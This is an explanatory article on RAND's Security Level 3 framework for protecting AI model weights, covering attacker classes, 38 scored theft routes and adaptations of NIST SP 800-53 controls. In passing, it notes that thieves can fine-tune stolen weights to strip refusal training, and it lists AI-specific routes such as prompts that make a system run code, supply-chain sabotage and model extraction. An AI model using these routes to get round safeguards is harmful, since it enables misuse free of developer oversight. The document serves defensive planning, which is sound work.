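# RAND's Security Level 3 framework for protecting AI model weights

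## What are model weights, and what does Security Level 3 mean?

RAND's Security Level 3 framework is a set of 262 security controls for protecting the weights of advanced AI models from organized cybercriminals and insiders (people who already have legitimate access). RAND, a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California, published the framework in August 2026. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Security Level 3, or SL3, is the third of five levels on a scale that ranks a developer's defences by how strong an attacker they can probably stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues), written for RAND in May 2024, set out the scale and the definition of SL3 that the framework uses.

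### What a thief gains from a copy

A large language model converts text into numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights are the multipliers and offsets in those layers. They start out close to random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time, over a vast body of text, until the predictions become good. RAND wrote in its newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) that the weights represent "everything a model has learned". The weights are stored in files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time.

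Producing those files costs far more than using them, and someone who steals them pays only to use them. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gave an estimate of less than half a cent for generating a thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

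The thief also needs hardware to run the model, some skill in machine learning, and the architecture, which is the plan of layers into which the weights fit. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to the cost of producing the weights, in an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

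Someone who steals the weights can also get around the developer's safeguards. Ordinary users reach a commercial model through an online service, where the developer can log their requests, filter them and close accounts. Running the model on private machines avoids all of these controls. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests, and the stolen weights retain that training. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further, and Nevo pointed out in the Rodriguez and Harris interview that such fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

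Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Once the copy is on someone else's machine, the developer cannot recall it or switch it off, and the new holder can easily make more copies. Nevo and colleagues knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had already "irreversibly leaked". They pointed to a Meta language model that appeared online in early 2023 and to a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

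The debate over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, also centres on developers losing control of the weights once they are out. Khawam (2026) starts from this premise in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and George Balston makes the same point in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the British defence institute RUSI. A thief who posts stolen weights causes the same loss of control, but without anyone first considering whether the model was safe to release.

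If a stolen model can help someone deliberately do something terrible, it can still do so after its developer has released a better one. Nevo made this argument when Rodriguez asked whether models age so quickly that a stolen one soon loses its value. He granted that aging matters for economic competition between countries, although even there a theft might give the thief years of advantage. His argument about harm is sound, but only for models with dangerous abilities. RAND described the assessment of such abilities as a "nascent field" and left it to others to decide which models deserve protection. It excluded models with published weights, since guarding one copy of a public file doesn't stop anyone from getting another.

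AI companies have other secrets, such as their training data and research methods. RAND chose the weights partly because so much spending goes into a single object, and partly because they are easier to guard. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many employees need to know it. Developers often scrape training data from public sources, so others can obtain much of it too. Weights are too large to memorize and slow to transfer, which gives a defender a chance to notice the theft, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the raw numbers. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer can't keep the weights in a room with no network connection.

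### The report of May 2024

*Securing AI Model Weights* grew out of an interim report that RAND issued in 2023. Nevo wrote the final text with Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and four RAND colleagues, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott. Nevo directs RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies, and his concern was future models. He told VentureBeat for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it seemed "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years, citing help with biological weapons as an example.

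Part of the problem Nevo and colleagues addressed was the lack of a shared vocabulary for security. By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a voluntary policy that tied a model's abilities to the precautions it would require, including security. Nevo and colleagues observed that such policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but contained no concrete plan for achieving that safety. General cybersecurity frameworks offered limited help because they increasingly let each organization define its own requirements. That suits a company whose failures hurt only itself, but when a breach could harm the public, it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether two companies that both promise "strong security" mean similar things. Nevo and colleagues wanted a "shared language between AI developers and policymakers", so that a description of a company's defences would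 also show which attackers they could stop.

RAND based that language largely on expert opinion. The team interviewed 32 people: six government national security staff, six information security experts from industry, eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six other senior staff at those companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half had worked at frontier AI organizations. They gave the team knowledge it could hardly have found elsewhere, but this also meant that the people who would bear the cost of the measures helped to set them.

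The team sorted attackers into five classes of increasing strength and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes to the weights. The team and the experts then estimated how likely each class was to succeed on each route, and the team derived the five security levels from those estimates. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The team described its final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

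### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities and numbers OC1 to OC5. It defines each class by the staff, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each class also has a title, such as "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", which is only illustrative.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting position |
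|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access |
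| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

From OC2 to OC3, the budget grows a hundredfold and the attacker goes from a lone hacker to a team. From OC3 to OC4, the budget grows only tenfold, but the attacker gains the powers of a state, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Nevo and colleagues treated the classes as thresholds on a continuum and acknowledged that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in many ways.

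Each security level answers to the class with the same number. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts. At SL2 it can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The wording for SL5 is weaker: such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. The definition of SL3 reads:

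> "A system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3)."

Nevo and colleagues list as examples many of the best-known criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, and groups that conduct industrial espionage.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, reprints these definitions unchanged. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate standard named after RAND's top level.

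### What "likely thwart" promises

Nevo and colleagues do not define "likely" as a percentage. The closest they come is scoring attack routes from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. For an OC3 attacker, tricking employees into giving up access scores 5. Finding and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix because its maker does not yet know about it, scores 4. Getting an agent hired by the company scores 1.

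These numbers describe attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 defences, not on one at SL3. "Success" means that the attack brought the thief closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. RAND used the scores to sort defences into levels. As a starting rule, it put a measure against a given route in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on that route. The SL3 list therefore covers routes on which a criminal group or an insider has a better than one-in-five chance against a weakly defended company, and it may leave out less promising routes. RAND then adjusted the lists after further rounds of consultation. How much risk remains once the defences are in place is a matter of expert judgement, and some experts told RAND that its SL3 measures should be somewhat stricter, while others said they should be somewhat looser.

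Each score also applies to a single operation. Nevo and colleagues warn that when many attackers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. Suppose a system stops nine in ten operations by criminal groups. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Nevo did a similar calculation for employees. If 50 people can read the weights in full, and the chief executive is 98 percent sure of each, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, a little over a third. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender can learn from a failed attack and one overlooked flaw can let in several attackers. Still, a company under constant attack needs a far lower failure rate per attempt than "likely" suggests in everyday use.

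SL3 does not promise protection against the state operations in OC4 and OC5. It covers the theft or copying of weights, but not misuse of a model through its ordinary online service or tampering with a model without taking it. It applies everywhere the weights are kept, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises.

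### Why criminals and insiders share a level

OC3 covers two kinds of attacker, a criminal group and an insider. The criminal group has ten professionals, a million dollars and its own attack infrastructure, but has to break in. The insider may have no hacking skill or budget but is already inside the organization, so a firewall that keeps out the criminal group offers little protection. Nevo and colleagues give a senior member of the research team as an example of such an insider.

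RAND grouped hackers and dishonest employees together at SL3 because it judged that robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the specific measures overlap only in part. The SL3 list therefore includes the measures for both, so a company that worries only about hackers still has to prepare for a dishonest employee before it can call itself SL3. The SL2 threat model leaves insiders out, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

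Grouping insiders with outside attackers also makes practical sense, because an outsider who steals an employee's password or takes over their laptop is hard for the company's systems to distinguish from that employee. Measures that limit what any one employee can do with the weights therefore also limit an intruder posing as one. For SL3, RAND requires defenders to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access or abilities, whether from being an insider, holding zero-days or having studied the system longer than its developers. Bribery further blurs the distinction, since a bribed engineer is an insider working for an outside group. In the 2024 scores, bribery rises from 1 for an OC2 attacker to 4 for OC3.

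Each OC3 score reflects whichever member of the class is best at that attack, so the scores together describe an opponent with both a syndicate's tools and a senior researcher's access. Few real attackers have both, which makes the grouping cautious. It also means that a company with excellent defences against hackers but weak ones against its own staff is not at SL3, and the scale has no separate label for that combination.

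For each level, Nevo and colleagues also wrote a benchmark listing the measures they estimated a system would need, at minimum, to meet that level's goal. Each measure had a short label, such as "insider threat program" at SL3. They called the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and left security teams to adapt them. Two companies could therefore put very different practices under the same label, so a detailed set of controls was still needed to specify what each measure required.

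## What did RAND publish in August 2026?

RAND's August 2026 framework for SL3 contains 262 security controls, which address 31 routes to the weights. A security control is a specific technical or organizational safeguard that a company can put in place and an outsider can check. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security and privacy controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal agencies.

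A catalogue of this kind can add a lot of detail to a label such as "insider threat program", which RAND listed for SL3 in 2024. SP 800-53 has an entry with the same name, PM-12, which requires a team from several disciplines to handle insider incidents. NIST describes further elements in the accompanying discussion, including a senior official responsible for the program, analysis that combines technical and non-technical information, and the involvement of lawyers. An auditor can then ask who is on the team, who runs it and what information it receives.

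The framework is a proposal. RAND has no power to make rules, and although the controls are adapted from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, the framework is not a NIST standard. Federal agencies have to use SP 800-53, but AI companies have no general duty to follow it or RAND's adaptation.

RAND released several other works on AI security in 2026, some with similar names and numbers. The study of research know-how by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published on July 20, lists 44 attack vectors and has its own scale of five "insight security levels" (ISLs). A company that protects its methods at ISL3 does not necessarily protect its weights at SL3. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published on August 4, presents a design for buildings that run trained models at SL5. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), helps organizations choose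 safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life and is not intended to replace compliance frameworks.

### How the NIST catalogue works

NIST issued the first edition of SP 800-53 in 2005, after the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required agencies to protect their information systems. The current revision, the fifth, dates from 2020 and has had smaller updates since. It contains more than a thousand entries, and NIST does not expect any organization to adopt them all.

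The entries fall into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. Access control (AC), system and communications protection (SC) and audit and accountability (AU) are largely technical. Personnel security (PS) includes screening staff and removing their access when they leave. Physical and environmental protection (PE) includes door locks and fire suppression. Supply chain risk management (SR) became a family of its own in the fifth revision. The first entry in nearly every family requires a written policy and procedures for the family's subject.

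Each control in a family is either a base control or an enhancement. A base control states the main requirement. AC-2, for example, has twelve lettered parts on managing user accounts, including who approves new accounts and how often someone reviews existing ones. An enhancement adds to a base control or makes it stricter, and has its own number in parentheses. AC-2(3) requires the organization to disable accounts that have expired, have no user, break its policies or have been inactive for too long. An organization selects an enhancement together with its base control, since the enhancement makes little sense alone.

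AC-2(3) leaves the organization to define "too long". Many entries contain blanks like this, which NIST calls parameters, for values such as a time limit, a list of staff roles or a type of information. One company might disable inactive accounts after a week and another after three months, and both could accurately report implementing AC-2(3).

Parameters let a tax office and a weapons laboratory use the same catalogue, but they also let each organization define its own requirements. RAND criticized general frameworks for allowing this in 2024. Adapting the catalogue to SL3 solves the problem only where the adapted text specifies the parameter values or sets limits on them.

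A companion volume, SP 800-53A, explains how to check the controls. It breaks each one into statements that an assessor can judge true or false by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, or testing the mechanism itself. Starting from the NIST catalogue makes it easier for an outsider to verify a developer's claims, because many security auditors already know this method and companies that sell cloud services to the US government have had to produce this kind of evidence for years.

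### From a baseline to a rule about weights

NIST gives agencies a starting set of controls called a baseline. An agency first rates the harm that would follow if a system's information leaked, if someone altered it, and if it became unavailable. Each rating is low (limited harm), moderate (serious harm), or high (severe or catastrophic harm). The system's overall rating is the highest of the three, and SP 800-53B lists the controls for that rating.

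The agency then adjusts the selection, a step NIST calls tailoring. It can drop a control that doesn't apply, such as one for wireless networks in a building that has none. It can replace an impractical control with a different safeguard of comparable effect. It can also add controls from outside the baseline, fill in the parameters, and write more specific instructions where the catalogue is too general. It also identifies controls that someone else already provides. For example, an AI developer that rents space in a cloud company's data centre relies on that company's guards and locks, but needs evidence that they work.

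CM-12, "Information Location", is an example of how a control can be tailored to model weights. It belongs to the configuration management family and is in NIST's moderate and high baselines. It requires an organization to record where it keeps a given kind of information. This matters for weights because a developer can't guard a copy it has lost track of. In the table below, the left column paraphrases NIST's text, and the right column gives an invented version for weights, not RAND's wording.

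| NIST's catalogue text | A version for model weights |
|---|---|
| Document the location of [information the organization chooses] and the components that store and process it | Document the location of every copy of the weights of each protected model, including snapshots saved during training, fine-tuned versions, compressed versions and backups |
| Document the users who have access to those components | List every employee, contractor and automated process that can read any of those copies |
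| Document changes of location | Record each new copy, transfer and deletion, with the time and the person responsible |
| Enhancement CM-12(1): use automated tools to find [the chosen information] on [chosen components] | Scan all research clusters, cloud storage and staff laptops every day for files that contain weights, and investigate any copy missing from the record |

Most of the work is deciding what counts as the protected information. A developer that wrote only "the released model" in the first blank would satisfy NIST's text but leave out the training snapshots, some of which may be nearly as capable as the finished model. It could also easily overlook compressed copies, which store each number less precisely. These copies are smaller and so quicker to steal, and they often perform almost as well as the original.

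The second row depends on NIST's definition of a user, which includes automated processes acting for a person. In an AI company, such processes do much of the reading and writing of weights, for example when a training run saves its progress. A list of employees alone would miss them. The last row adds a requirement that is not in the original. NIST left no blank in CM-12(1) for how often to scan, so a company could scan once and stop. Whoever tailors the control has to add "daily", or some other interval, and justify the choice.

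Even the tailored version does not prevent theft by itself. An accurate record helps the developer decide where to apply its other controls, and an unexplained copy can be an early sign of trouble. But researchers copy weights constantly, and a daily scan that flags hundreds of legitimate copies will either slow them down or lead the security team to ignore the alerts.

NIST calls a tailored selection an overlay when an organization publishes it for others with the same kind of system. An overlay can be stricter or looser than the baseline it modifies. NIST has published one for industrial control systems, where a security measure that interrupts a machine may endanger people. With an overlay, organizations don't each have to repeat the same analysis, and outsiders can compare several companies against one text. Thiergart and colleagues also based their separate SL5 Standard on SP 800-53.

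### How much the number 262 tells

NIST's baselines for the fifth revision contain 149, 287 and 370 controls. The table compares RAND's set with these baselines and with a selection from FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services. The FedRAMP selection adds controls to NIST's moderate baseline.

| Set | Controls | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST low baseline | 149 | Systems whose failure would do limited harm |
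| RAND's SL3 framework | 262 | Model weights, against cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| NIST moderate baseline | 287 | Systems whose failure would do serious harm |
| FedRAMP moderate baseline | 323 | Cloud services that hold federal data of moderate sensitivity |
| NIST high baseline | 370 | Systems whose failure would do severe or catastrophic harm |

These figures are not evidence that SL3 is slightly weaker than the protection of an ordinary government system with a moderate rating, because the two sets of controls have different purposes. NIST's baselines cover every kind of failure, including accidents. The moderate baseline has 23 entries on contingency planning alone, for matters such as backup sites and recovering a system after a disruption. Even the low baseline has entries on emergency lighting and water damage. These do little to stop someone from copying a file, so a set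 of controls against theft can leave most of them out without becoming weaker.

Conversely, some controls that are clearly relevant to theft are missing from all three baselines, even the high baseline, which has 370 controls. SC-7(10) ("Prevent Exfiltration") requires an organization to prevent the unauthorized removal of information and to test its ability to do so. AC-3(2) requires two people to approve actions the organization selects. NIST leaves organizations to add these controls when they need them.

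The baselines also rest on assumptions that fit SL3 poorly. In the catalogue's fourth revision, in 2013, NIST said that its baselines did not specifically address insider threats, among other situations, and told organizations facing them to add controls. The baselines do contain some measures that hinder insiders, such as separating duties so that nobody controls a whole process, but an organization can't assume that a standard baseline provides the defence against insiders that SL3 requires.

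These differences arise because NIST's ratings describe how bad the consequences of a failure would be, while RAND's levels describe the strength of the attacker. A system might hold extremely sensitive information that only amateurs are trying to steal, or information of modest value that attracts a skilled criminal group, so there is no general way to convert a NIST rating of "moderate" or "high" to a RAND security level.

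Control counts are also somewhat arbitrary, because merging or splitting entries can change the total without changing any requirement. NIST counts each enhancement separately, so account management counts as one control in the low baseline, seven in the moderate and nine in the high, but the base control's twelve parts count as one. Comparing NIST's totals with RAND's 262 is meaningful only if both are counted in the same way.

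NIST's own rules for contractors show that a count of requirements can mislead. SP 800-171 sets out what companies must do to protect sensitive but unclassified government information, and NIST derived it largely from the moderate baseline. When NIST revised it in 2024, the number of requirements fell from 110 to 97, which made the rules look lighter, but the number of individual points for an assessor to check rose by about a third.

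The number 262 is more useful as a rough indication of the work involved. A company has to assign each control to someone, implement it, keep evidence and repeat the checks. A developer with a mature security program will already have done some of that work, and its cloud provider will be responsible for some. The strength of the resulting defences depends on which controls are in the set, how strictly their parameters are set, and whether they apply to every copy of the weights.

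### NIST's own overlays for AI

NIST is developing its own adaptations of the catalogue, called overlays, for different uses of AI. The project is named *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). Until October 20, 2026, NIST called it Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It changed the name because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The project is not limited to machines more intelligent than people. Documents issued before the change keep the old wording.

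NIST has proposed five overlays. One covers organizations that adapt and use generative models, such as large language models, and another covers those that use and fine-tune predictive models, which classify or forecast. Two cover AI agents, one for single agents and one for groups. The fifth, "Security Controls for AI Developers", is closest to RAND's subject. NIST says the series will address components including model weights, training data and configuration settings.

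NIST's overlay project is at an early stage. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026, for discussion at a workshop. It asked for comments by mid-February to consider for a first public draft. The project's page, as updated in October 2026, still listed no such draft for any of the five overlays. By then RAND had published a full set of controls on a narrower subject. RAND can choose whom to consult, whereas NIST normally invites public comment before completing a guideline.

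The January outline (NIST, 2026) assumes that an organization has rated its AI system as moderate and has already put in place the moderate baseline and organization-wide measures such as policies. The overlay then addresses the risks that come from AI when training, deploying and maintaining a model. An organization that uses several types of AI can combine overlays. Because an overlay would be applied on top of the 287 controls in the moderate baseline, its length would reveal even less than the length of a baseline.

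NIST's series has broader aims than RAND's framework. NIST wants to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it has to consider people who corrupt a model or knock it offline as well as people who steal it. It organizes the work by how people use AI, while RAND starts with one asset, one kind of harm and a specified class of attacker. RAND's approach gives a developer worried about theft a clearer target, because RAND specifies which attackers the defences should stop. That target is of little use to a hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will need a bed, which has more reason to worry about whether the predictions are sound.

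MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has used the same catalogue for another purpose. Its SAFE-AI report recommends controls from the fifth revision against threats to AI systems, and discusses the risk that remains after an organization applies them. One of its main concerns is the supply chain. Because training a large model costs so much, MITRE expects most organizations to obtain models from elsewhere, with little or no means of judging the risks of running them. Those organizations need protection from hidden flaws that a model may contain, whereas RAND's controls protect a model from theft. A company that builds one model and runs others from outside faces both problems, and can use the catalogue for both.

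## Which routes to the weights does the framework cover?

The framework's controls address 31 routes to the weights, compared with the 38 that RAND listed in 2024. RAND estimated then that 29 of the 38 were feasible for OC3, the class of criminal groups and insiders. The 2024 list is therefore a good guide to what a developer aiming for SL3 has to defend against, though the two lists don't match exactly.

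### The 38 routes in the 2024 report

RAND collected possible routes from published literature and from the experts it interviewed, then looked for cases in which attackers had used them successfully against real digital systems. It found such cases for the vast majority. Where public evidence was missing, it kept a route if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, as with several attacks specific to AI. It also kept a few advanced methods because several experts said that states had used them in cases that never became public. It left out attacks that rarely help anyone steal weights, such as corrupting a model's training data.

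The table lists all 38 routes in RAND's nine categories. The number after each route is its 2024 score for an OC3 attacker, where 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success and 5 means more than 80 percent.

| Category | Routes and OC3 scores |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Flaws that already have a fix (4); reported flaws without a complete fix (3); individual zero-days (4); a large supply of zero-days (2) |
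| Compromising existing credentials | Deceiving staff, or social engineering (5); guessing or cracking passwords (3); using exposed passwords and keys (4); expanding access already gained (5) |
| Undermining the access control system | Weak encryption or authentication (2); deliberate backdoors (1); flaws in the system's code (2); secrets on which a protocol depends (2) |
| Bypassing the main security system | Mistakes in configuration or policy (3); less secure copies of the data (3); less secure ways of logging in (2) |
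| AI-specific | Existing flaws in machine learning software (4); sabotage of the machine learning supply chain (4); prompts that cause a system to run code (4); model extraction (1); model distillation (2) |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching networks with no outside connection (2); side channels (1); eavesdropping and wiretaps (2) |
| Unauthorized physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems (3); planted portable devices (4); access to devices in other places (3); evading entry controls (1); defeating hardware protection (1); armed break-in (1); military takeover (1) |
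| Supply chain | Services and equipment (4); outside code in the organization's software (4); vendors who hold information (2) |
| Human intelligence | Bribery and cooperation (4); extortion (4); placing a candidate (1); leverage over the organization (1); access that the organization approves (2) |

Much of the list is ordinary hacking. To run unauthorized code, an attacker uses a flaw in a program to make a computer follow their instructions. In an attack that Google disclosed in January 2010, intruders used a zero-day in a Microsoft web browser and stole some of Google's intellectual property. An attacker who compromises credentials logs in as somebody else. Lapsus$, a criminal group whose members included teenagers, took source code from Microsoft in 2022 through a single compromised account. RAND named both companies among organizations that had invested heavily in security and still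 suffered severe breaches.

Undermining the access control system means making it accept a forgery. Microsoft disclosed in 2023 that hackers based in China had obtained one of its signing keys, used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in, and got into email accounts at about 25 organizations. Bypassing the system is simpler, because the attacker looks for something the defender forgot to protect, such as a spare copy of the weights on a neglected server. In 2019 a lone hacker used a badly configured firewall to take data on more than 100 million customers and applicants of the bank Capital One.

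The AI-specific routes run through the software and services that AI developers use. In December 2022, someone planted a malicious package that computers installed automatically with a test version of PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models. The package copied files from those computers and sent them out. This category also includes extraction and distillation, which use a model's outputs to copy it.

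Nontrivial access covers data that an attacker can't reach over an ordinary connection. Side channels are physical traces, such as radio emissions, from which someone can infer what a machine is processing. Networks with no outside connection are vulnerable too, because people still carry files in and out. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, probably reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant on removable drives, though it damaged centrifuges instead of stealing data.

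Some physical attacks don't involve breaking in. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. In January 2022 the FBI warned that the criminal group FIN7 had been mailing malicious USB drives to American companies.

In a supply chain attack, the intruder goes through a supplier. Russian intelligence hid code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update in 2020. Human intelligence means getting people to help, willingly or not. The same year, a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million, the whole budget RAND assumes for an OC3 operation, to plant malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested the man.

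None of these attackers took model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of weights as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches. The Meta and Mistral leaks don't contradict this, because in both cases the developer had given a copy to outsiders and someone passed it on. The evidence for the 38 routes therefore comes mostly from thefts of other things, such as source code, email and customer records. It applies fairly well to weights, which are also files on networked computers, though much larger ones.

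The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Criminals are more likely to reveal themselves, because they often demand a ransom or advertise what they have stolen.

### How the experts scored each route

RAND asked the experts to score the routes, showed them the provisional results and invited corrections. It then held workshops where they could discuss the scores in person. It disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't use a route that its members had already used several times.

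Each score reflects whether the weakness exists in the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the costs and risks. The attacker's ability includes carrying out any earlier attack the route depends on, so multiplying the scores for successive steps would not give the chance of a complete theft. It would count some of the difficulty of the early steps twice.

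Three routes show how differently the scores can rise from one class to the next.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even an amateur has a 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding by exploiting a flaw that already has a fix. Once a software maker releases a fix, the flaw is no longer secret, and attackers can look for organizations that haven't installed the fix. The scores assume SL1 defences, which include only "moderately frequent" software updates. Stronger attackers use this route too. In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose fix had been available for about two months. US prosecutors later charged four members of China's military over the breach.

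Placing a candidate means getting one's own agent hired. The score rises from 1 for OC3 to 3 for OC4, where attackers have a state's help. A criminal group would have to find someone who could pass as a qualified applicant, get the job and then wait for access to the weights. A state can do this more easily. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security training company, found that it had hired a North Korean operative with a stolen American identity, despite video interviews and a background check. Bribery scores 4 for OC3, so by these estimates a developer at SL3 should worry much more about an employee who takes a bribe than about an agent planted by a criminal group.

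A military takeover scores above 1 only for OC5, where the chance is 20 to 40 percent. A powerful army would have little trouble seizing an ordinary technology company's offices, so the low score probably reflects how rarely a government would accept the consequences. Unwillingness to attempt one probably also explains why an armed break-in scores 1 for OC3, a class that includes well-funded terrorist groups.

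Across the whole table, 10 routes score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is between OC2 and OC3, where the 14 added routes include bribery, extortion, wiretaps and direct physical access to sensitive systems. A company moving from SL2 to SL3 therefore has to deal with nearly twice as many routes, and many of the new ones are outside the usual work of a computer security team.

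The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers, so the scores are most dependable for the classes that matter at SL3. They also largely agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual forms of network access, and especially about side channels and large supplies of zero-days. Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the estimates for the AI-specific routes. The experts also agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk on many of the routes, including some outside the human intelligence category.

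RAND marked seven routes where the nature of the attack could change very rapidly: all five AI-specific routes, social engineering and password cracking. The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, so the scores for these seven routes are the most likely to be out of date.

RAND thought its assessments might underestimate the threat, because attackers may know of routes that the experts didn't, and new tools can make an old route easier. Cost estimates can also make a theft look harder than it is. Even if a browser flaw costs $500,000 to find, an organization that already has it can use it again for much less. RAND raised this point mainly about states, though it also applies to a criminal group with established tools.

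The scores are also coarse. Ten of the 29 routes within OC3's reach score only 2, and a small change of opinion could move some of them below the 20 percent line and so out of the set that matters at SL3.

### From 38 routes to 31

Nine routes scored 1 for OC3 in the 2024 table. Under RAND's starting rule for sorting defences into levels, defences against eight of them first become necessary at SL4, and defences against the ninth, a military takeover, at SL5.

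| Route out of OC3's reach in 2024 | OC4 score | OC5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoors in the access control system | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Evading physical entry controls | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating hardware protection | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |
| Placing a candidate | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organization | 3 | 5 |

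These nine are the most natural candidates for removal from a list meant for SL3. Removing them would account for most of the difference between the two lists, but it would leave 29 routes, not 31. (RAND counted eight such routes in its text, although its table shows nine. Removing eight would leave 30.) The 2026 list therefore can't simply be the 2024 list without the routes that scored 1. It might keep some of them, split an old route into several or add new ones. This comparison is an inference from the 2024 scores, not RAND's account of how it arrived at 31.

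RAND has also adapted its 2024 scheme to research know-how, in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that sorts 44 routes into nine categories. Someone can give away a research insight in a short conversation or learn it by glancing at a screen, which is impossible with weights. The routes depend on what a company is protecting and how finely RAND divides them, so readers can learn little about which routes changed by comparing totals.

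There is much less doubt that SL3 controls must address each of the thirteen routes that score 4 or 5 for OC3, which means a better than 60 percent chance of success. Social engineering and expanding existing access score 5. The other eleven are known flaws, individual zero-days, exposed credentials, the three AI-specific routes that don't rely on copying outputs, planted devices, suppliers' services and equipment, outside code, bribery and extortion.

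Four of the nine routes that scored 1 involve physical access, more than in any other category. By the 2024 estimates, a developer at SL3 still has to keep unauthorized people away from its machines, but it doesn't have to withstand an armed raid.

### What it means to address a route

A control addresses a route if it makes the attack harder, slower or easier to notice, even if the attack can still succeed. For example, training employees to recognize deceptive messages addresses social engineering, although some employees will still be deceived.

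Most routes need several controls, and one control can affect many routes. For example, AC-6 in the NIST catalogue, "Least Privilege", limits each user to the access their work requires. This makes a stolen password less useful, and it also restricts a bribed engineer or a supplier with an account on the company's systems. Limits on outgoing data affect even more routes, because almost any thief who reaches the weights over a network still has to move them out, but these limits do little against someone who walks out with a storage drive.

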